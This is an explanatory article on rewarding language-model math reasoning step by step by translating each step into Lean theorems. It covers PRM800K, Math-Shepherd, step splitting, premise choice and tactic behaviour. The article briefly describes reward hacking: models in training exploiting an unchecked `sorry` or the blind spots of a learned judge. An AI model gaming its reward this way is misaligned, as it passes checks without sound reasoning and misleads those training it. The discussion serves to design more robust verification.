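# Checking natural-language reasoning step by step in Lean as a process reward

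## Process rewards, Lean, and the reason for joining them

A process reward is a training signal that depends on the quality of a language model's reasoning steps, whereas the more common outcome reward depends only on the final answer. Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a small core program then checks. Since about 2025, several research groups have combined process rewards with Lean. A model writes a solution in ordinary prose, software translates the steps into Lean and tries to prove them, and the results either serve as rewards during training or help pick the best of several solutions.

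### Rewards for the final answer

A language model that faces a mathematics problem usually writes out its reasoning before it answers. This written reasoning is its chain of thought, and a step is one unit of it that a person or a program judges by itself. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, illustrate this with a small problem: the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5, so what is the numerator? With $x$ for the numerator, a correct chain of thought might run:

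1. The denominator is $3x - 7$, so $x/(3x-7) = 2/5$.
2. Then $5x = 2(3x - 7)$.
3. Then $5x = 6x - 14$.
4. So $x = 14$.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces many such solutions, a scorer gives each one a number, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For problems with a known answer, the scorer can be a few lines of code. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual rule, which is a reward of 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. RLVR, short for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the common name for this set-up. It doesn't require anyone to read the solutions, and it has no trained judge that the model could fool.

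The code checks only the last line, though. Suppose another solution expands incorrectly and gets $5x = 6x + 14$ in step 3. That equation gives $x = -14$, but the model drops the minus sign and ends with 14. The two errors cancel, so the solution earns the full reward. A solution that is correct through step 3 but then mistakenly gets $x = -14$ earns nothing.

Lightman and colleagues found signs that solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning harm the training of reward models (models that score solutions). They trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions and varied only the source of the labels. One set of labels came from checking final answers. Another came from a large reward model that had learned to judge individual steps, though it too gave each solution a single label, right or wrong. The large model's labels worked noticeably better, which the paper attributes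 to their greater accuracy on right answers with wrong reasoning. It also cautions that MATH, the benchmark of competition problems used in the experiment, arguably over-emphasizes this weakness of final-answer checking.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a common way of turning rewards into training updates, and it makes the problem easy to see in numbers. The model samples a group of $G$ answers to the same problem, which receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Each answer then gets an advantage, its reward relative to the rest of the group:

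$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The index $t$ runs over the tokens (word fragments) of answer $i$, but every token in an answer has the same advantage because the right-hand side doesn't depend on $t$. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely, within limits that keep each update small. Take four answers to the fraction problem: the sound one, the one with two cancelling slips, one that ends in $-14$ and one that ends in 7. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are $+1, +1, -1, -1$. The line "$5x = 6x + 14$" therefore gets the same advantage as the correct expansion, and the three correct lines above "$x = -14$" get a negative one. If only the first answer had been right, its advantage would have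 been about 1.73 and the others' about $-0.58$. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages most when the rewards in a group are nearly all alike, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this as one of the method's biases. If all four answers had been right, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the problem.

### Where step labels come from

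A process reward needs a judgement on every step. Lightman and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there was no simple way to automate this, so they used human labellers. The labellers read solutions by a model built on GPT-4 and marked each step positive (correct and reasonable), negative (incorrect or unreasonable) or neutral (ambiguous, such as a step that is technically valid but a poor idea). They stopped at the first wrong step. To make better use of the labellers' time, the team mostly showed them solutions that had a wrong final answer but that the current reward model rated highly. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

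The team trained a process reward model on these labels to estimate, after each step, the probability that the step is correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities. When the model picked the best of many sampled solutions, its pick was right on 78.2% of a 500-problem sample from MATH. On recent exam questions in physics, chemistry and mathematics it reached 72.9%, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. These results show only how well the reward model selects solutions, because Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use its scores to train the model that writes them. They also report that an earlier comparison, on grade-school mathematics, found similar final performance whether supervision was based on steps or on final answers.

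A PRM800K label records a careful reader's opinion of whether a step is sensible as well as logical. Labeling took so much time that Lightman and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human labelers for their controlled comparisons.

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the reader with sampling. To label a step, a model continues the solution from that point several times (eight, in the main dataset), and a program checks how many continuations reach the known answer $a^*$. With $N$ continuations that end in answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$, there are two versions of the label:

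$$y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if some } a_j = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

No human labels the steps, but the computing bill is considerable: a ten-step solution needs eighty continuations, and the dataset has roughly 440,000 solutions. (The survey by Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, attributes the labels to symbolic tools, which is a mistake.)

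These labels estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from a given step, which can differ from whether the step is correct. After the wrong line "$5x = 6x + 14$", one continuation in eight may test its result against the original fraction and correct the error, which gives the wrong line a hard label of 1. A correct step can get a 0 if the rest of the problem is too hard for the model that writes the continuations. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, call such scores prospective, in contrast to a retrospective check of whether the step itself holds. In practice the two often agree. The hard labels in *Math-Shepherd*, with four continuations per step, matched human judgement on 86% of 160 hand-labelled steps, but *SCAN* (2025), which tries to clean up such labels, describes the noise as considerable.

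Both datasets date from 2023 and are still used as baselines, but the process reward models of 2025 and 2026 learn from a wider range of sources. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, list human annotation, sampled continuations, automated verification, signals derived from final answers, and the model's own uncertainty. A popular method is to have another language model write the labels. *ScalePRM* (2025) does this without reference answers. A verifier model reads about 64,000 solutions, in some variants sixteen times each, and its pooled judgments become the training data. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains directly on a judge model's probabilities. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), automatically generated labels can still be worse than those of a language-model judge or a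 human, but it helps to keep only the examples on which different labelling methods agree (consensus filtering).

Deng and colleagues introduce a confidence score for each step, computed from statistics on how a mixture-of-experts model routes each token through a few of its many sub-networks. Models that used this score to revise their solutions did better than they did with rival process reward models in 29 of 30 settings and tied in the other. But the score measures how the computation went, and a model can be confident in a step that is wrong.

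Formal tools have also been used to label steps. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses chains of symbolic reasoning and labels each step by whether it is valid given the steps before it. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used Lean to label 152,005 steps in 10,634 prose proofs without human annotation.

But if the labels only serve to train a process reward model, the judge during reinforcement learning is still a neural network with blind spots, and the model in training is rewarded for whatever that network scores highly, even when the score is wrong. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned step judge makes the reward gameable and opaque again, after answer-checking had removed both problems, whereas a program's verdict is "checked rather than predicted". That paper deals with typed program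 components. For mathematical prose, the obvious program to use is a proof assistant.

### What Lean checks

The last step of the fraction problem makes a three-line theorem in Lean:

```lean
theorem last_step (x : ℝ)
    (h : 5 * x = 6 * x - 14) : x = 14 := by
  linarith
```

The first line names the theorem and declares $x$ to be a real number. The second gives a hypothesis, labeled `h`, and, after the colon, the goal $x = 14$. The proof follows `by` and consists of a single tactic, `linarith`. A tactic is a command that proves a goal or reduces it to simpler ones, and `linarith` searches for a proof by linear arithmetic. Both `linarith` and the real numbers come from Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, so the file must begin with `import Mathlib`. If the goal were $x = -14$, `linarith` would fail and Lean would report an error.

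A tactic is ordinary software and may have bugs, so it outputs a proof in Lean's underlying logic, and a separate program, the kernel, checks that proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as having the minimum machinery needed to construct and check expressions of this logic. The kernel is kept small because it is the only part a user has to trust, and the user can let tactics or language models look for proofs in any way they like.

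In Lean, `sorry` is a placeholder that closes any goal, true or false, with a warning. It has legitimate uses, such as checking that a statement is well-formed before anyone tries to prove it. But a training program that ignored the warning would give full reward for every `sorry`, and models trained with reinforcement learning often learn to exploit such gaps. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that the command `#print axioms` lists the assumptions behind a proof and shows a hidden `sorry` as `sorryAx`. The same page groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. For high-stakes cases, it recommends a tool that rebuilds the proof in a sandbox and confirms that it proves the statement in a separate, trusted file.

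When the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. This assumes that Lean's logic is sound and the kernel's code is correct, assumptions about as safe as any in this field. The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what the prose meant, because it has no access to the prose. If the theorem above used the natural numbers ℕ instead of ℝ, it would be false. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so $0 - 14 = 0$, and $x = 0$ would satisfy the hypothesis. No prover could prove the theorem, even though the step in the chain of thought was correct. The opposite error is just as easy to make. If the translation lists $x = 14$ among the hypotheses, the proof is trivial and its acceptance is no evidence that the step is correct.

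Autoformalization is the machine translation of natural-language mathematics into a formal language. Earlier work, as Liu and colleagues describe it, mostly translated statements from collections that people had written. In step checking, the input is one line of a model's own reasoning, which may be wrong, and the check misses the mistake if the translator silently corrects it. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) needs no translation because its model writes Lean directly, and it rewards individual tactics, but most mathematical reasoning by language models is in prose.

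### The scheme in four moves

Step checking in Lean comes down to four moves, and each of them raises a question.

1. Split the chain of thought into steps. How much reasoning belongs in one step, and which of the earlier lines may it take for granted?
2. Translate each step into a step statement, a Lean theorem with the step's premises as hypotheses and its conclusion as the goal. Does the theorem match the prose, and what happens to steps that have no reasonable Lean version, such as an argument from a diagram or a remark about strategy?
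3. Prove the step statement with automated methods. If they find no proof, is the step wrong, is the translation wrong, or did the prover run out of time?
4. Reward the model according to the verdicts, the results of these checks. Which tokens should get the credit or the blame?

The last question is easy to overlook because a system can check each step without giving credit for each step. Liu and colleagues, for example, feed the sequence of verdicts for a solution into a small network that returns a single score, which they use to choose among sampled answers. If basic GRPO used such a score as its reward, the solution with the two cancelling slips might well get a lower reward than the sound one, but its correct second line and its wrong third line would still have the same advantage.

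## What a step is and how it becomes a Lean statement

Lean can check a step only if the step asserts something. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi et al., 2026) defines a reasoning step as a piece of text that asserts some conclusion on the basis of some assumptions. The assumptions cause at least as much trouble as the conclusion.

A small problem will show most of this. Find the smallest positive integer that leaves remainder 2 on division by 3 and remainder 4 on division by 5. A model might write:

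1. $n = 3k + 2$.
2. List the candidates: 2, 5, 8, 11, 14.
3. Their remainders on division by 5 are 2, 0, 3, 1, 4.
4. So 14 satisfies both conditions.
5. 14 is the smallest.

### Where to cut

Real solutions rarely come with numbered steps, so software has to find the boundaries. A simple way is to split the text at full stops and line breaks. Liu and colleagues tried this for *Safe* and found that it can split the text much too finely, and sometimes in the wrong place, because a full stop may be a decimal point. For example, it splits "this implies that $n = -0.4 + 2m$" into "this implies that $n = -0$", which is a different claim from the original, and "$4 + 2m$", which isn't a claim.

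They use a language model to divide a solution into steps, and split on punctuation only when the model's output can't be read as a list. Their prompt contains solutions from PRM800K that are already divided into steps, along with an instruction not to change the text even where it is wrong, because a model that corrected a mistake while copying out the steps would hide it from the check. In one of these solutions, the unknown is written as $3k + 2$ and the values $k = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4$ are tried in turn to reach 14. This solution has 24 steps, against five in the version above. Some of the 24 only state a plan and make no claim, and others (such as "So $k = 0$ does not work") make little sense without the two lines before them.

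Splitting at punctuation has another weakness, which *StepProof* (Hu, Grechuk and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with a worked solution of $14u \equiv 46 \pmod{100}$. Cutting the solution at full stops produces the "step" "Make sure you see why this is the case", which no proof assistant can check. It also leaves a justification after the step it justifies. The solution multiplies both sides of a congruence by 7, and only the next sentence mentions that 7 has an inverse modulo 50, which is why the multiplication is reversible. A human reader hardly notices the order, but software that checks from top to bottom reaches the multiplication before the fact that justifies it.

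The size of the steps matters too. Very small steps are easy to prove, but there are more of them to translate, and each translation can introduce an error. With very large steps, the prover has to fill in everything the model skipped, and it may fail. It may also succeed, which is worse for a process reward because mistakes inside the step can go undetected. In the earlier solution to the fraction problem, two slips cancel and the final answer, 14, is right. If the software treats everything from $5x = 2(3x - 7)$ to $x = 14$ as a single step, Lean's `linarith` tactic proves it at once, and the check misses both slips. If the whole solution is one step, the check tests only the final answer, which takes less work to check directly.

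There doesn't seem to be an agreed size for a step. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, limit it indirectly by allowing each step fewer than five premises. But even a well-chosen step can take a lot of work to formalize. Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeanTutor*, a paper on a proof tutor for students, that people accept "by symmetry" as rigorous, while the formal version can be long-winded.

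### The step statement

Cornish and colleagues write a step statement, the Lean theorem that stands for a step, in the general form

$$\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_n \vdash \psi$$

where the $\varphi_i$ are the premises and $\psi$ is the conclusion. Some premises are facts, such as $a > b$, and some only fix the type of a variable, such as "$a$ is a real number". The theorem is true if $\psi$ holds for all values of the variables that satisfy the premises. To refute it, a prover needs only one set of values for which the premises hold and $\psi$ doesn't.

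A translator has to produce only this statement. It usually ends in `sorry`, which a prover then tries to replace with a proof. The proofs below are short enough to write out. The line "$n = 3k + 2$" becomes:

```lean
theorem step1 (n : ℕ) (h : n % 3 = 2) :
    ∃ k : ℕ, n = 3 * k + 2 := by
  exact ⟨n / 3, by omega⟩
```

Here `n % 3` is the remainder when $n$ is divided by 3, and `∃` means "there is". The proof uses the quotient `n / 3` as the required $k$ and proves the rest with `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic with whole numbers.

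The prose leaves out that $k$ is a whole number. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) points out that mathematicians rarely restate such type constraints at every step, and that readers infer them from the context. A translator has to infer them too, because if $k$ were a real number here, the conclusion would be true of every $n$, and proving it would establish nothing about remainders.

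"List the candidates" is harder. Taken literally it is an instruction, so there is nothing to prove. One could read it as the claim that all five numbers leave remainder 2 on division by 3, which is true but doesn't rule out that the model missed one. The end of the solution depends on the list being complete, so the better translation is:

```lean
theorem step2 (n : ℕ) (h : ∃ k : ℕ, n = 3 * k + 2)
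    (hn : n < 15) :
    n = 2 ∨ n = 5 ∨ n = 8 ∨ n = 11 ∨ n = 14 := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  omega
```

The bound $n < 15$ does not appear in the prose. Without it the statement is false, because 17 is also of the form $3k + 2$. So the translator has to guess which premise the model left implicit and add it.

The table of remainders is the easy case, with no variables and no hypotheses:

```lean
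theorem step3 : 2 % 5 = 2 ∧ 5 % 5 = 0 ∧ 8 % 5 = 3 ∧
    11 % 5 = 1 ∧ 14 % 5 = 4 := by
  decide
```

The tactic `decide` computes the answer. If the model had given 4 as the remainder of 8 divided by 5, a faithful translation would contain `8 % 5 = 4`, and no proof would exist. Cornish and colleagues require translators to turn valid steps into true statements and invalid steps into false ones. They add that this isn't sufficient, because a translator that turned every valid step into $0 = 0$ and every invalid one into $0 = 1$ would meet the requirement but lose nearly all the steps' content.

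### Claims and inferences

One can ask whether the conclusion of a step is true, or whether it follows from what the model wrote earlier. Published systems don't always make clear which they are asking, and the Lean statements are different. For "14 satisfies both conditions" they are:

```lean
theorem step4_claim : 14 % 3 = 2 ∧ 14 % 5 = 4 := by
  decide

theorem step4_inference
    (h₁ : 14 % 3 = 2) (h₂ : 14 % 5 = 4) :
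    14 % 3 = 2 ∧ 14 % 5 = 4 := by
  exact ⟨h₁, h₂⟩
```

Lean checks the claim by recomputing both remainders. It checks the inference by taking one fact from the list of candidates and another from the table of remainders, and the proof only combines them.

Both theorems are true, so for a correct solution the choice makes no difference. Suppose instead that the model makes the mistake about 8 and concludes that 8 satisfies both conditions. The claim is false, so `decide` fails. The inference passes, because its hypotheses now include `8 % 5 = 4` and the conclusion follows from them. When inferences are judged, only the table of remainders fails, which is where the model went wrong. Judging inferences therefore looks like the better policy if training should penalize only the faulty line. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues instead label every step after the first failure as incorrect,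 whether or not it follows from the step before.

However, when we judge only the inference, any conclusion follows from a false hypothesis. For example, `8 % 5 = 4` is false, so every theorem with that hypothesis is true, and "so $2 + 2 = 5$" would pass as easily as "so 8 satisfies both conditions". A later mistake that has this line among its premises therefore goes undetected.

Mistakes about an unknown are less drastic. In the fraction problem, the wrong line $5x = 6x + 14$ implies $x = -14$ and not $x = 14$, so a check with that line as its only premise still catches a dropped minus sign. But if the translator also includes the earlier, correct equation $5x = 2(3x - 7)$, the two equations contradict each other and every goal is again provable.

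The choice of premises is therefore a design decision, and systems differ. When a model transforms an inequality, Liu and colleagues take the old inequality as the premise and the new one as the goal, though their prompt also lets the translator add facts from the question or earlier lines. Hu and colleagues add each sentence the proof assistant accepts to the premises for checking the next one. Accepted steps can't contradict each other as long as the problem's own assumptions are consistent. However, a user may defer the proof of a sentence and continue as if it were true, which makes contradictions possible again.

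A third approach is to list the premises of each step. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* had models write each step with a minimal set of premises, and it calls a step that draws on information outside that set a "grounding error". Cornish and colleagues recover the premises after the solution is written. A language model maps which lines of the solution depend on which, and each line together with the lines it directly depends on forms one reasoning step. They inspected 210 lines by hand and found the dependency graph correct for all those from grade-school problems and for 94 to 97% of those from harder sources. The mistakes were missing links, unnecessary links and unnecessary lines. A missing link can make a correct step unprovable, and an unnecessary link can introduce a contradiction, but they report that none of the mistakes made a step invalid.

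"14 is the smallest" needs more than facts about 14:

```lean
theorem step5 (m : ℕ)
    (h₃ : m % 3 = 2) (h₅ : m % 5 = 4) :
    14 ≤ m := by
  omega
```

Since $m$ is a parameter, the theorem covers every natural number that meets both conditions. The word "positive" in the problem needs no separate hypothesis, because 0 leaves remainder 0 and so fails the conditions. A careless translator might reuse "14 satisfies both conditions" for this step, and the prover would prove it. But the same kind of translation would also pass the false claim "29 is the smallest", because 29 satisfies both conditions too. If the theorem above concluded `29 ≤ m` instead, it would be false, with $m = 14$ as a counterexample.

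`omega` proves `14 ≤ m` from the two conditions without using the list of candidates. If the model had listed only 2, 8 and 14 and declared 14 the smallest, its conclusion would pass even though it never ruled out 5 and 11. Adding the model's own lines as hypotheses doesn't help, because a goal that is provable without them is still provable with them. So an inference check in Lean can't show that a provable conclusion lacks support in the prose. The check can distinguish good reasoning from bad when the conclusion depends on a premise, as $x = 14$ depends on an equation for $x$. Much of competition mathematics has conclusions like this, but a good deal of arithmetic doesn't.

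### When a step interprets the problem

Word problems add something that the remainder problem hardly has, which is a translation from ordinary life into equations. Liu and colleagues give the example of a shirt whose sale price is \$14.40, which is 60% off the original price. The model's step is that the original price was \$36. Its step statement is:

```lean
theorem test (sale_price original_price : ℝ)
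    (h₀ : sale_price = 14.40)
    (h₁ : sale_price = 0.4 * original_price) :
    original_price = 36 := by
  sorry
```

Their prover replaced the `sorry` with a few lines of rewriting and linear arithmetic. The example shows, as they intended, that Lean can do numerical computation. But Lean checks only that, if 14.40 is 0.4 times the original price, the original price is 36. It doesn't check that someone who gets 60% off pays 40% of the price, because that reading of "60% off" is already in the hypothesis `h₁`.

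A model might misread the problem, take 14.40 to be 60% of the original price and answer \$24. If the translator writes the correct reading into the hypotheses, the goal `original_price = 24` is false and the check fails. If the translator follows the model and writes `0.6 * original_price`, the check passes, because $14.40 / 0.6$ is 24. Both approaches are defensible. Following the model tests the inference as the model made it, but only going back to the problem tests the claim itself and can catch the misreading.

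At some point a person or a model has to decide what the English means, even if the reading of "60% off" is checked as a step of its own. Suppose the hypothesis `h₁` is `sale_price = original_price - 0.6 * original_price` and the goal is `sale_price = 0.4 * original_price`. Lean proves the goal easily, but `h₁` is itself a reading of "60% off". The definition of a step statement still holds, provided that a modelling step enters as a premise and Lean checks only what follows from it.

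### From whole solutions to single sentences

The idea of checking prose mathematics with a proof assistant is older than step checking in Lean. *Don't Trust: Verify* (Zhou, Staats and colleagues, 2024) used Isabelle, another proof assistant, to choose among complete solutions. For each problem, Google's Minerva model writes 64 solutions in prose. A formal theorem has to be an assertion, so the method adds each solution's answer to the question, as in "what is the other number? Show that it is 248." A language model translates this into a formal statement, ten times per solution, and also turns each solution into a sketch of a formal proof, which has the main steps but leaves the small gaps to Isabelle's automated provers.

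Isabelle checks the steps of the sketch in order. The attempt fails if a step can't be proved or if something is still unproved at the end. A solution counts as verified if any of its ten attempts succeeds, and the final answer is the most common one among the verified solutions. If no solution is verified, the method takes an ordinary majority vote.

Because the translator could change the problem, Zhou and colleagues added two filters. In the first, they replace the goal with "false" and run the provers again. If a prover finds a proof, the hypotheses contradict each other (a mistranslation might require both $x > 0$ and $x < 0$), and they discard the statement. This test would also catch step statements that pass only because their premises are contradictory. In the second, the language model judges whether its own translation is faithful. This filter is weaker, and they acknowledge that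 it rejects some good translations and misses some bad ones.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a majority vote over solutions from the 62-billion-parameter Minerva model was right on 67.2% of problems. Voting only among verified solutions raised accuracy to 71.4% when the same model translated the problem statements, and to 79.4% when GPT-3.5 translated them. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the extra eight points came from better translations.

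It is less clear how much the reasoning steps contributed. In one experiment Zhou and colleagues left out the sketches and had the provers attack the formal statement directly, so that only the answer was being checked:

| Percentage of problems solved | Number theory | Algebra | Prealgebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 23.7 | 60.8 | 59.2 |
| Verified, without sketches | 29.2 | 60.7 | 60.3 |
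| Verified, with sketches | 31.9 | 61.8 | 61.0 |

Removing the model's steps leaves two thirds of the improvement over voting in number theory and none of it in algebra, where the improvement was only one point. Sometimes the steps were essential. In one problem, two numbers have least common multiple 3720 and greatest common divisor 8, and one of them is 120. The provers couldn't show directly that the other is 248, but they could once the sketch included the model's observation that the product of the two numbers is $3720 \cdot 8$. Solutions to the same problem that only stated an answer failed.

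Don't Trust: Verify checks a solution step by step but gives one verdict on the whole solution. If the second sentence fails, the proof stops and later sentences get no verdict. StepProof, by Hu and colleagues, also uses Isabelle but judges each sentence as a separate small proposition. A language model formalizes the sentence, and Isabelle checks it using the sentences it has already accepted. A failure affects only that sentence, which the system can translate again.

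They compared this with whole-proof translation on GSM8K, using a small open model, Llama 3 8B. With one attempt, 6.10% of solutions passed completely, slightly more than the 5.30% for translating the whole proof. The difference in time was larger, with the average proof time for solutions that passed falling from 215 to 130 seconds. When the system could retry each failed step up to ten times, 27.9% passed. Their own version of Don't Trust: Verify, with the same model and 64 attempts, reached 25.3%. The numbers of attempts aren't really comparable, because the step-by-step system retries single steps and Don't Trust: Verify retries whole solutions.

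The results for individual steps are more useful. After up to ten tries per step, 49.5% of solutions had at least one proved step, and 38.1% had at least half their steps proved. A whole-proof check would have given no credit for most of these partial successes. But the solutions were GSM8K's own, which Hu and colleagues treat as correct, so the system failed to confirm at least one step in nearly three quarters of correct solutions. Hu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the sentences, many of which have no provable formal version. Their set-up must also have contributed, since they used an 8-billion-parameter model and only Isabelle's basic library.

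They tested their explanation on 100 number theory problems by editing the solutions by hand. In their printed example, they deleted sentences with no formal content and put the statement that 7 has an inverse before the multiplication that needs it. The number of solutions that passed completely rose from 6 to 12. This supports the idea that how a solution is divided into steps matters, although some of the rise is automatic, because deleting a sentence that can never pass helps a solution pass without making anything easier to prove.

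Patel and colleagues also compared step-by-step and whole-proof translation, this time in Lean, on basic arithmetic proofs whose prose they wrote themselves. Their translator, GPT-4o mini, was also given a reference proof. It got 56.8% of individual tactics right when translating one step at a time, against 51.8% when translating the whole proof at once. Whole-proof translation did better on complete correct proofs, with 26.7% against 18.0%. Step-by-step translation did better on incorrect proofs, which they made by having a program delete a step, with 30.1% against 21.9%. All three pairs of error bars overlap, so these differences are weak evidence. They are consistent with the intuition that a translator given the whole argument can make the parts fit together, while one given a line at a time has less opportunity to smooth over a gap.

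### Who writes the formal side

In the systems so far, a translator works on prose that the reasoning model has already written. The advantage is that that model needs no special training and can write in any style. Liu and colleagues use GPT-4o as the translator and instruct it to translate every numerical operation, however simple, and to skip other obvious steps. The drawback is that the translator has to guess, as described above, what type $k$ has, how far the list of candidates goes and what "60% off" means, and its choices may differ from those of the model that wrote the solution.

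The reasoning model could instead state explicitly what each step means. Chen and colleagues have it attach to each piece of prose a short structured record of the step's premises and formal conclusion, which a prover then checks. Because the record lists the premises, nobody has to guess which earlier lines the step depends on. But the prover checks only the record, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the records may leave out part of the reasoning.

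They arrived at this after a more ambitious plan failed. They first asked 7-billion-parameter models to write the prose and complete Lean proofs together. Few of the proofs compiled. Those that did relied too much on general-purpose tactics such as `simp` and didn't match the prose well, so they were of little use for checking the reasoning. Calling the prover while the model was still writing also slowed training badly.

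Larger models can translate proof steps into Lean, at least well enough to produce data. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write each sentence of a proof together with its Lean counterpart, so that a compile error can be traced to exactly one sentence. A second model still has to check that the sentence and the Lean code agree, because the first can write a pair that doesn't match. The method works only for proofs written in this paired form from the start, so a solution that already exists in prose still has to be translated into Lean.

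## What a passed or failed check shows about a step

A step passes its check when a prover finds a proof of the step statement and Lean's kernel accepts that proof. The statement is then true, and the remaining doubt is whether it means the same as the step. We can conclude much less from a failed check, because provers often miss proofs that exist.

### What the tactics can prove

The cheapest way to look for a proof is to run general-purpose tactics one after another. These are the main ones, following the descriptions in the Lean community's list of tactics:

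| Tactic | What it does | A step it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| `norm_num` | evaluates expressions made of numbers | $3/8 + 1/4 = 5/8$ |
| `ring` | rewrites both sides of an equation into a standard form and compares them | $(x+3)^2 = x^2 + 6x + 9$ |
| `linarith` | searches for a contradiction among linear equations and inequalities | $5x = 6x - 14$, so $x = 14$ |
| `nlinarith` | adds facts about squares and products, then works like `linarith` | $x \ge 5$, so $x^2 \ge 25$ |
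| `omega` | solves linear problems about whole numbers, including remainders | $2x = 2y + 1$ has no whole-number solution |
| `simp` | simplifies the goal with library lemmas that carry a `simp` tag | $x + 0 = x$ |
| `aesop` | searches through combinations of registered rules | "$p$ and $q$", so "$q$ and $p$" |

The tactics overlap in what they can prove. According to Imperial College London's teaching page *norm_num*, the `norm_num` tactic is for goals about numbers, but it calls `simp` and so can also prove $x + 0 = x$.

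`linarith` works by contradiction. To prove $x \le 14$ from $5x = 6x - 14$, it assumes the opposite, $x > 14$. The hypothesis rearranges to $x - 14 = 0$ and the assumption to $x - 14 > 0$, which together give $0 > 0$. It proves $x \ge 14$ in the same way, and the two inequalities together give $x = 14$.

`nlinarith` also multiplies pairs of known facts and adds the products to its list of facts. For example, multiplying $x - 5 \ge 0$ by itself gives $x^2 - 10x + 25 \ge 0$, or $x^2 \ge 10x - 25$. Since $x \ge 5$, the right-hand side is at least 25, so $x^2 \ge 25$. Everything after the multiplication is linear arithmetic, with $x^2$ treated as a separate unknown.

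A failed check means different things for different tactics. According to Mathlib's documentation, `linarith` is a decision procedure over dense orders such as the rational and real numbers. So if `linarith` fails on a step about real numbers that involves only linear equations and inequalities, the statement is false. This doesn't hold for whole numbers, where `linarith` can't show that $2x = 2y + 1$ is impossible, because the equation has the fractional solution $x = y + 1/2$. `omega` can, but Miller, Böving and colleagues (2024) explain in a thread on the Lean community's chat forum that it leaves out some special cases of the full procedure and treats a product of two unknowns as a single new unknown. It therefore can't conclude that $mn \ge 4$ from $m \ge 2$ and $n \ge 2$, which `nlinarith` can do by multiplying the two facts.

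No tactic could close all these gaps. In another thread on the forum, Rodriguez, Dillies and colleagues (2024) note that non-linear equations in whole numbers are undecidable in general, so no program can settle every one of them.

### Provers that write whole proofs

Many correct steps need several tactics in the right order. In the fraction problem, the model rewrites $x/(3x-7) = 2/5$ as $5x = 2(3x-7)$. `linarith` fails here because $x$ also appears in the denominator. A proof has to clear the fraction first, which requires showing that $3x - 7$ isn't zero.

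A language-model prover writes a complete proof as text, and Lean runs it. Liu and colleagues print an example from *Safe*, for the claim that a certain denominator is zero exactly when $x + 4 = 0$. The step statement is

$$|x+4|\,|x-1| + |x+4|\,|x+5| = 0 \iff x + 4 = 0.$$

The prover's proof splits into cases by the signs of $x + 4$, $x - 1$ and $x + 5$, removes the absolute values with a version of `simp`, and finishes each case with `nlinarith`. These tactics are routine, and the prover's contribution was finding the combination.

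If Lean rejects the proof, the prover can write another. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.1$, the chance that at least one succeeds is 57% for 8 attempts and 81% for 16. With $p = 0.01$, the chance for 16 attempts is only 15%.

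Single steps are much easier to prove than whole problems. Liu and colleagues cite a DeepSeek prover that proved 60.2% of miniF2F, a benchmark of school, competition and undergraduate problems, with a budget of 16 × 6,400 samples. It proved 3.4% of a set of olympiad-level problems. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 proved over 80% of Liu and colleagues' step statements with only 16 samples per statement and no tree search.

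Since the kernel checks every proof, a poor prover can only produce more failures.

### "Not proved" and "false"

Suppose a model writes "$x^2 = 9$, so $x = 3$". The step statement is false because $x$ could be $-3$, so every prover will fail on it. If the checker records only "not proved", the result is the same as for a correct step whose proof the prover missed.

For some goals without variables, the tactic `decide` distinguishes a false goal from one it can't evaluate. The Lean community's *1.2. Automation* shows that `decide` reports having proved $1 \ne 1$ false, but reports only a failure when it can't compute a proposition's truth value.

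Otherwise, the checker can look for a proof of the negation. It has to negate the whole theorem, including the "for all $x$":

```lean
example : ¬ ∀ x : ℝ, x ^ 2 = 9 → x = 3 := by
  intro h
  have h₁ := h (-3) (by norm_num)
  norm_num at h₁
```

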